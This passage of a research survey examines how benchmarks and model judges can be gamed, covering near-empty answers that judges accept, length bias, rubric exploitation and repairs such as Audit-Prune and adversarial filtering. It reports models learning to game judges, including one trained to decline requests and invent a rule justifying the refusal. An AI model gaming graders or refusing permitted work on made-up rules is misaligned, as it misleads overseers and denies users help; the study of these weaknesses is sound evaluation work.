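Two simple defences failed. The first kept the judge's real prompt secret and published only reworded versions, but a reply optimized on those versions still won 92.1% of comparisons when the Llama 3 8B judge used the original prompt. The second was a filter for improbable text, which the hand-written reply passed.

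### Near-empty answers to questions with a known solution

Model judges can accept empty answers even when they are given the correct one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B judged whether a model's responses were correct. The judge saw each question, a reference answer and the model's response. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only a phrase that introduces a solution, and the judge kept accepting it.

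The researchers then tested judges on ten near-empty responses to questions from five datasets, three of them mathematical. Four of the responses were blank space or punctuation, and six were short phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The table shows how often judges accepted these responses on average, the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset, and how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect).

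| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

All of these judges are well behind current models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often today's best judges would make the same mistake.

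The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted only 0.7% of the near-empty responses on a dataset of general questions, but 25.6% on the MATH dataset and 28.2% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A developer who tested it only on general questions would have concluded that it rarely accepts such responses.

Larger judges weren't consistently better. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted fairly few near-empty responses and agreed well with people, while the 32- and 72-billion versions accepted more. The smallest, with 0.5 billion, accepted the fewest, but its agreement with people was only 0.10, so its low acceptance rate doesn't show that it can recognize correct answers.

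The weakness matters for answer matching, because Chandak and colleagues tested their judges only on genuine attempts to answer.

### Changing the prompt or retraining the judge

Removing the question from the judge's prompt greatly reduced how often it accepted these answers on maths. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its average acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. The judge may have been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution, rather than the response, with the reference. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

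Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining worked better. The researchers started with 160,000 graded responses that another team had used to train a judge. They added 20,000 examples containing only the first sentence of a model's solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled them all incorrect. Qwen2.5-7B trained on this mixture accepted near-empty responses 0.1% of the time overall, and at most 2.9% of the time for any one response on any one dataset. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it hadn't just learned to reject more answers.

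The other team's judge, which started from the same Qwen model and trained on the 160,000 responses alone, already had an average rate of 1.1%, so most of this improvement didn't come from the added examples. They mainly helped with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples, so the retrained judge had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. But the test covered only near-empty responses, and the researchers leave open whether other cues, such as a closing claim that the work was checked, would make the judge accept a wrong answer.

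### Length and style

Length and formatting can tip a close comparison in a response's favour, as padding did with three of five judges in Soumik's test, but they can't replace an answer.

AlpacaEval 2.0 tries to remove the effect of length with a regression. In simplified form, it estimates the probability that a model's response beats the reference model's response:

*P*(win) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* + *bd*)</sup>)

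Here *d* is how much longer the model's response is than the reference response, *b* is the effect of length on the judge's choice, and *a* is the preference that remains when the lengths are equal. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate the regression predicts when *d* is 0. Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.4 per 100 words. If the model's responses are all about 100 words longer, they win about 60% of the time, but their length-controlled win rate is 50%. Style control adds terms to the regression for features such as headings and lists.

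Like HealthBench Professional's length penalty, the method doesn't distinguish filler from useful detail. People also prefer longer responses. In comparisons that AlpacaEval's developers had people label, they chose the longer response 64% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time, so GPT-4's preference for length was only slightly stronger than theirs. Llama 3 70B chose the longer response 78% of the time.

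Length control also raised the null model's win rate, from 76.9% to 86.5%, even though its reply didn't contain an answer. The reply was short, and the regression compensates for the disadvantage of short replies, which is reasonable when they are concise answers.

### Why judges that agree can still be fooled

Llama 3 70B and Omni-Judge, a specialized judge, both had an agreement of 0.81 with people, but Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of near-empty responses and Omni-Judge accepted 14.3%. The agreement scores didn't reflect this difference because the researchers measured them on ordinary attempts at the questions. A judge can match people on all of those attempts and still accept every near-empty response.

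The same is true of entire leaderboards. Ecosyste.ms' *AlpacaEval*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation, reports a correlation of 0.98 between the benchmark's length-controlled ranking and Chatbot Arena's, where people vote for the better of two responses. This is good evidence that the judge ranks ordinary models much as people do, but the null model, which people would have ranked last, could still come first.

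Agreement between judges gives no more protection, because they may share a weakness. Suppose three judges all reward answers with many citations. In ordinary answers, citations usually accompany well-supported claims, so the judges agree with one another and with people. But an attacker can add citations that don't support anything, and all three judges will wrongly pass the answer.

PReMISE, a May 2026 study by Roy and colleagues, measured how closely judges agree when they use a rubric and how often a model can exploit it. The model made 500 attempts to exploit each criterion in a rubric. On one dataset of conversations, three judges agreed almost equally under two rubrics (0.805 and 0.811, where 1 is perfect), but attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time against the first rubric and 29.5% against the second.

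A rubric that is harder to exploit isn't necessarily better. Its criteria may just be vaguer or narrower, which gives an attacker less to exploit. The rubrics that resisted attack best had very narrow criteria. On the dataset where the researchers checked, only 3% of those criteria applied to a typical prompt.

The researchers also tried to repair rubrics they had derived from people's choices between responses. A model read examples of the judge's mistakes and proposed edits, such as capping the score of any answer with a false claim or giving no credit for headings that add nothing. The researchers kept an edit only if, on separate examples, it made attacks less successful without reducing agreement between judges.

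| Rubrics | Successful attacks | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 |
| Repaired, with agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.519 |
| Repaired, with no limit on lost agreement | 29.9% | 0.488 |

More than a third of attacks still succeeded after the more cautious repair. The repaired rubrics were also no better at predicting which responses people preferred (64.9% accuracy, versus 65.0% before). The same models attacked and judged the rubrics before and after the repair, so the repair might help less against a different attacker.

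### Results from 2026

The second version of Arena-Hard uses GPT-4.1 as its judge instead of GPT-4, which the null model had fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that GPT-4.1 also accepts a kind of non-answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to satisfy a small judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to decline requests, invent a rule that justified declining, and then endorse its own decision. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred its responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

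Training produced these non-answers, whereas the null model's reply was designed. They emerged even though the researchers had added a rule to the judge's prompt to prevent attempts to manipulate the score.

A stronger judge can also miss the problem. The researchers trained the small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, used them to train other models, and then evaluated those models with gpt-oss-120b. When the small judge didn't reason first, the trained model's scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell while its scores from the small judge kept rising, which exposed the problem. When the small judge did reason first, gpt-oss-120b also gave the trained model undeservedly high scores. The two kinds of small judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on ordinary responses, so agreement again didn't predict whether gpt-oss-120b would expose the problem.

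Other tests have found judges behaving correctly. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of identical answers and checked whether they declared a tie. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B did so for all 102 pairs, under both neutral and stricter instructions, though a test of this size could miss an error rate of up to about 3%. A third judge, gpt-oss-120b, picked a winner in two pairs.

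An older model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a different result on blank answers. It picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two blank answers, although it declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical text. Those 80 comparisons repeated just two prompts, one with empty answers and one with only spaces, so they are weak evidence of a general problem. A benchmark can avoid the issue by rejecting blank answers before judging.

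A judge that always declares a tie would pass the test of recognizing identical answers, so Usami and colleagues also paired each answer with a worse one of similar length. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82.4% of the time with neutral instructions, but only 58.8% with the stricter ones. In a larger experiment with 485 items, Qwen3.5-35B met the researchers' overall standards on both tests. But with the strict instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested whether a response had followed precise instructions.

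## Can a benchmark be repaired once a shortcut is found?

Most repairs weaken a shortcut without eliminating it. Developers have rewritten answers, deleted predictable items and changed the format of questions. The table shows, before and after four such repairs, how well a probe or a model could do without the intended ability.

| Repair | Benchmark | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
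| New wrong answers | Ukrainian judges' exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, question hidden (chance is 25%) | 38.6% | 16.8% |
| Deleting pairs with strong cues | TruthfulQA, two options | AUC of the six-feature probe (chance is 0.5) | 0.715 | 0.528 |
| Deleting predictable questions | VSI-Bench | Fine-tuned video model, video hidden | 44.7% | 32.0% |
| Deleting items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess | Ukrainian judges' exam | Haiku, question hidden | 38.3% | 20.4% |
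| | | GPT-5.6, question hidden | about 60% | 51.5% |

### Rewriting the wrong answers

In January 2025, the TruthfulQA team replaced the original options with one true and one false answer per question. They chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception the question targets and, where possible, to resemble the true answer in format and length.

The new version has only two options, so neither can be the odd one out, which removes the shortcut people knew about. The options are also close in length. But the six-feature probe and the model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned on the options alone both score well above chance, so another shortcut remains.

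*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* describes a more systematic rewrite of the judges' exam. Wrong answers can stand out because they don't sound like real law, so Ovcharov replaced them with real statements of law, taken from the right answers to other questions in the same legal specialisation and matched for type and length. On 197 rewritten items, Sonnet's score with the question hidden fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. Its score with the question visible fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%, so the items were still answerable.

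But Sonnet's score of 16.8% is well below the 25% expected by chance, so its choice still gives information about the answer. A test-taker who knows this can discard the option Sonnet would pick and guess among the other three, for an expected score of (100% − 16.8%) / 3, or 27.7%. If Sonnet scored 16.8% on a test with two options, picking the other option each time would score 83.2%.

Ovcharov considers the rewritten items as exploitable as the originals, but discarding one option on them gains less than three points over chance, while Sonnet gained nearly 14 on the originals. A rule that picks the odd one out might do better, because the new wrong answers resembled one another more than the right answer, but Ovcharov did not test one. Choosing replacement wrong answers that resembled the right answer reversed the pattern instead of removing it, and no way of choosing them brought the score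 to chance.

Using a language model to write the new text may introduce new shortcuts. With the question hidden, Sonnet scored 38.1% on 113 items whose wrong answers it had written itself, compared with 27.4% on the original versions. The sample is too small to be sure of the difference. Chandak and colleagues found a larger difference when a model had written both the questions and the options. Their fine-tuned model scored 61% on a machine-written imitation of MMLU, compared with 39% on MMLU itself.

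### Adding a counterpart to each item

A developer can also keep the existing items and add new ones that cancel the cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe how the developers of VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, did this. For each question and picture in the first version, the developers added another picture for which the same question has a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures has to answer both items the same way, so it gets at most one of the two right.

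This protects against any cue in the question, even one that nobody has noticed. Niven and Kao's negated arguments, which brought BERT down to 50%, work on the same principle. But the counterparts are hard to find. Balepur and Rudinger searched 7,611 existing questions for such pairs and ended up with a test of only 820.

### Audit-Prune

Deleting items is easier than writing new ones, and nobody has to check new text for errors. Namjoo and colleagues developed a method called Audit-Prune for benchmarks that pair a right answer with a wrong one. It needs a probe and a target AUC, for which they used their six-feature probe and 0.53. The program then repeats four steps:

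1. Fit the probe to the remaining pairs, which gives each feature a weight.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it supports the pattern the probe relies on.
3. Delete the pair with the highest score.
4. Recalculate the AUC by cross-validation, and stop if it has reached the target.

The score of pair *i* is

*b<sub>i</sub>* = Σ |*β<sub>f</sub>*| × |Δ<sub>*i*,*f*</sub>|

Here *β<sub>f</sub>* is the weight of feature *f*, and Δ<sub>*i*,*f*</sub> is the difference between the true and the false answer on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole.

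Suppose that true answers tend to contain more negations and more words. In one pair, the true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negation but has fewer words than the false answer. If negation has a weight of 0.8, the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The difference in length adds nothing because it goes against the trend. A pair in which the false answer has more negations and more words scores 0 on both features, so the program tends to keep it as a counterexample.

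After reaching the target, the program restores any deleted pairs that don't push the AUC back above 0.53. On TruthfulQA, it deleted 403 pairs and restored 89, leaving 476 of the original 790. The program refits the probe after each deletion. When the researchers instead scored every pair once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

The final AUC is 0.528, and the probe's accuracy is 52.2%. Random subsets of 476 pairs kept an AUC of about 0.715, so the smaller size doesn't explain the drop. But the program used this same AUC to choose which pairs to delete, so a low value was expected and is little evidence about cues outside the six features. Running Chandak and colleagues' options-only test on the 476 pairs would show how much a language model could still infer from the options alone.

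### Did the cleaned version work better?

Namjoo and colleagues tested the cleaned set by using it as training data. They trained nine classifiers to recognize true statements, each built on the internal representations of a different language model. They trained each one twice, once on all 790 pairs and once on the cleaned 476, and then tested both versions on the 131 pairs in which the cues point to the false answer.

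| Classifier built on | Trained on all pairs | Trained on cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 63.4% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4% | 68.7% |

Eight of the nine classifiers improved, five of them by more than chance could easily explain. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to the cues, none of the nine changed significantly. This is good evidence that training on the deleted pairs had made the classifiers rely on style. Two still scored below 50% on the reversed pairs, however. The six-feature probe chose the false answer in every reversed pair even after training on the cleaned set, so style still slightly favors the true answer in the remaining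 pairs.

The classifiers' results concern training, but most people use TruthfulQA to compare models. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 models with downloadable weights and at most 14 billion parameters on the full and cleaned versions. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. For random subsets the same size as the cleaned version, it averaged 0.961, and 8% of those subsets scored below 0.915. So cleaning changed the ranking slightly more than deleting pairs at random usually would. A stable ranking shows that the benchmark still works much as before, but not that it has become more accurate, because models that all benefited equally from the cues would also keep their order.

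The cleaning also changed what the benchmark covers. All 37 categories kept at least one pair, and Namjoo and colleagues describe the deletions as broad. But only one of ten politics questions and six of 22 superstition questions remained, compared with 14 of 16 on misquotations. The true answer to a superstition question is often that nothing happens, which is probably why so many were removed. With fewer of these questions in the benchmark, a model loses fewer points for repeating superstitions.

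### Iterative Bias Pruning and AFLite

Brown and colleagues used a similar procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, on VSI-Bench, the test of spatial understanding in videos. A random forest that never sees the videos gives each question a bias score. The procedure deletes a batch of questions with high scores, refits the random forest and rescores the rest. It stops when it has deleted a set number of questions or no score is above a chosen limit. Rescoring is needed because deletions can create new patterns. If the procedure deletes many counting questions whose answer is two, for example, three may become the best constant guess.

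The program deleted 937 of 3,056 questions, including 37% of the counting questions and 26% of those about the order in which objects appear. Brown and colleagues then retested LLaVA-Video-7B, which they had fine-tuned on similar questions. Its score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.6 points.

The cleaned version separates visual ability from guessing better than the original, but not by as much as the lower blind score suggests. Fine-tuning raised the score on the cleaned version by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 points without it. A model that couldn't see the video could therefore still get about two thirds of the improvement, down from about nine tenths on the original benchmark.

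Both methods are based on adversarial filtering, which developers have used since 2018 to remove easy items while building a dataset. AFLite, a version introduced with the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande, first uses a fixed language model to convert each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the dataset, counts how often they predict each held-out item correctly, deletes the most predictable items, and repeats the process.

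AFLite works without anyone naming the cues, but it can't distinguish a cue from a legitimate reason why an item is predictable. When Namjoo and colleagues used it to cut TruthfulQA to 476 pairs, the six-feature AUC was 0.603, compared with 0.528 for Audit-Prune. The comparison is biased towards Audit-Prune because only Audit-Prune was designed to optimise that AUC.

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the history of filtered datasets as an arms race. Models scored 47% on HellaSwag when it came out and 93% within about two years. On WinoGrande, scores rose from 79% to 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that larger models kept finding subtler cues, although the models could also have become better at the tasks. Scores on tests that show only the answer options are stronger evidence that cues survive filtering. HellaSwag's developers had filtered it adversarially, yet Chandak and colleagues' model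 could answer most of it from the options alone, and did even better on GoldenSwag, a version other researchers had cleaned further.

### Filtering against one model

Ovcharov's main experiment tested whether filtering a benchmark with one model protects it from other models. Ovcharov deleted every item in the judges' exam that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly in at least five of eight blind trials. Random guessing would meet that threshold on only 2.7% of items. This left 8,128 of 11,990 items, and Haiku's blind score on them was 20.4%.

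GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly without seeing the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, and Sonnet 32.0%, although Haiku's results had suggested that the exam was free of shortcuts.

The filter did find items that models can answer blind. On a sample of the deleted items, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% blind, and ten of the other 11 models that took no part in the filtering scored between 51.8% and 73.0%. GPT-5.6's scores on the deleted and remaining items suggest that it would have scored about 60% blind on the whole exam, so deleting a third of the items lowered its blind score by only about nine points.

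Filtering can also lower some models' scores more than others'. The items that survive are mostly those on which Haiku's favourite option is wrong, so models with similar preferences tend to choose the same wrong option. Models that agreed with Haiku's blind choices more often tended to lose more from the filtering. The correlation was 0.89 across 12 models but fell to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which answers A to nearly everything, so the effect is plausible but not established.

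Ovcharov expects filters built with today's models to fail against later ones. The experiment shows that a low blind score from the filtering model is no evidence that a stronger model would also score low. It covers only one exam and one filtering model, so it can't show that filters always fail this way.

Ovcharov contrasts this with a study of 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims, in which researchers kept every case but deleted the wording that revealed its outcome. Their classifier predicted the outcomes almost as well as before, which suggests that the facts of the cases were also informative. Deleting a cue keeps every item in the test but requires knowing what the cue is. On the judges' exam, the cue may be that only the right option sounds like real law, which can't be deleted from an option.

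### Filtering against every model in the comparison

Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies. *MIRAGE* describes B-Clean, a stricter procedure for image benchmarks that deletes every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. An optional step is to train a text-only model on the deleted questions and remove any remaining questions it can answer.

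This deals with the transfer problem for the models in the comparison, but each new model requires another round of filtering, which leaves a different set of questions. The filtering also deletes many questions that models got right by luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) applied the rule to the blind answers of five models. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with the 69.9% it would have flagged if the five models had guessed independently. It flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions without a yes-or-no answer, which are much harder to get right by guessing.

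After such filtering, every model in the comparison has a blind score of zero on the remaining questions. Like the 16.8% on the rewritten exam, this score reflects a bias in the test. A model that can't make out the image and falls back on its usual guess will now nearly always be wrong, when some of those guesses should have been right by luck.

New benchmarks often filter out questions with shortcuts from the start. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception with 2,876 questions, removed or rewrote questions that a reader could answer from the text alone. It also removed questions that were too easy for some models, but doesn't name them. If any of those models are also in the final ranking, the selection could have put them at a disadvantage.

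### Options that point into the question

Changing the format can remove the clues from the options. Ovcharov ran the blind test on 1,655 multiple-choice items from LEXam, a benchmark based on Swiss university law exams. Each question lists numbered statements, and the test-taker chooses which are correct from options such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% from the options alone. With the questions included, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%.

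Ovcharov concludes that LEXam is immune by construction, because an option such as "i and iii" has no legal content to recognize. This is slightly overstated. If the options were "i", "i and ii", "i and iii" and "ii and iii", a test-taker might guess that statement i is true because it appears most often. The blind scores suggest that LEXam's options reveal little in this way, but the options in another exam with the same format might reveal more.

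The format also moves the legal statements into the question, which the blind test hides from the model. If false statements in the list tend to contain words such as "always", a model could still use that cue on the real test. Checking for this would require a test that shows the model the statements but not the rest of the question.

Answer matching goes further by removing the options. Chandak and colleagues found that this can change what a test measures. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they compared whether a model chose the right option with whether it solved the same problem without options. Agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because the model chose the right option for problems it couldn't solve. Without options, a model can't compare or eliminate them, but its score then depends on a model that judges the answers, and some of these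 judges have accepted nearly empty answers.

### Building in a known floor

A benchmark designer can calculate in advance what trivial strategies will score. Su and Zhang did this with Relational Countdown, the number puzzle on which a fixed answer outscored all their models. Six ways to order the numbers and four choices for each of the two operations give 96 possible expressions. Their program kept a puzzle only if exactly one of the 96 reached the target, so a random guess succeeds 1.0% of the time.

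A fixed answer here is an arrangement such as "the first number times the third, minus the second". The best one solved 13.2%, or 66 of the 500 puzzles. If all the arrangements were equally likely to be right, the best one would typically solve about 12 by luck. The way the program chose targets must therefore favour some arrangements. The benchmark was designed with shortcuts in mind and still had one, but its designers knew how many puzzles the shortcut solved.

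The two floors make a low score easier to interpret. The best model scored 9.4%, which is between them, so its score isn't enough to show that it can do the arithmetic.

The same approach can also confirm an ability. In another task, a model had to write a structured record with two users and an action that refers to them correctly. Two of the 2,160 valid records were right in each case, so guessing randomly among them would score 0.09%. The best fixed record scored 1.6%. LLaDA-8B scored 92.0%, far above both. A shortcut that uses part of the input could still score higher than a fixed answer, so these floors are also lower bounds on what shortcuts can achieve.

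### Would removing every cue remove useful knowledge?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing a dataset can't succeed completely, and that complete balance would be undesirable. Suppose an item has two features and the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. Neither feature alone predicts the answer, so the dataset is balanced by Gardner and colleagues' standard, but the two together still determine it. Balancing the combinations as well would mean adding a copy of each item with the opposite answer, which would leave nothing to learn. The same would happen to a language dataset if its developers balanced every combination of words.

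They also argue that people need default assumptions. When someone asks for the name of the US president, they usually mean the current one, unless further context, such as a year or the name of a television series, calls for a different answer. A model trained on data in which no answer was more likely than another would have no such default.

They partly answer this themselves, accepting in their own paper that balancing removes some misleading cues and can help models generalize. Brown and colleagues provide another part of the answer by defining a shortcut by its effect. Under that definition, a developer has to remove only the correlations that let a test-taker succeed without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

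Deleting a benchmark question about a fact also doesn't remove that fact from a model. But the remaining questions may no longer represent the subject, as happened with TruthfulQA's politics questions.

### Reporting the floor beside the score

If a developer can't remove a shortcut without distorting the test, or can't remove it at all, the remaining option is to publish the score the shortcut can produce. For a multiple-choice benchmark, Ovcharov recommends reporting each model's blind score next to its normal score, along with the score its preference for certain answer positions would produce alone. The table gives these scores for four models on the filtered judges' exam. The scores with the question come from a sample of up to 400 items.

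| Model | With the question | Question hidden | Position preference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 95.8% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6% | 29.2% | 28.7% |

GPT-5.6 could answer about half of the items without the questions, but seeing the questions made the difference on at least 44% of them.

Some recent benchmarks already publish such figures. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.2% with the images and 20.4% without them. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark of the same kind, tests models once without the image and once without the question.

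Each model's blind score reflects only the cues that model could find, so a developer should also report the best score from any rule or fine-tuned probe. On the two-option TruthfulQA, the developer would list three numbers beside a model's score: 50% for guessing, 68.9% for choosing answers by six features of style, and 83% for a small model trained on the answers alone.
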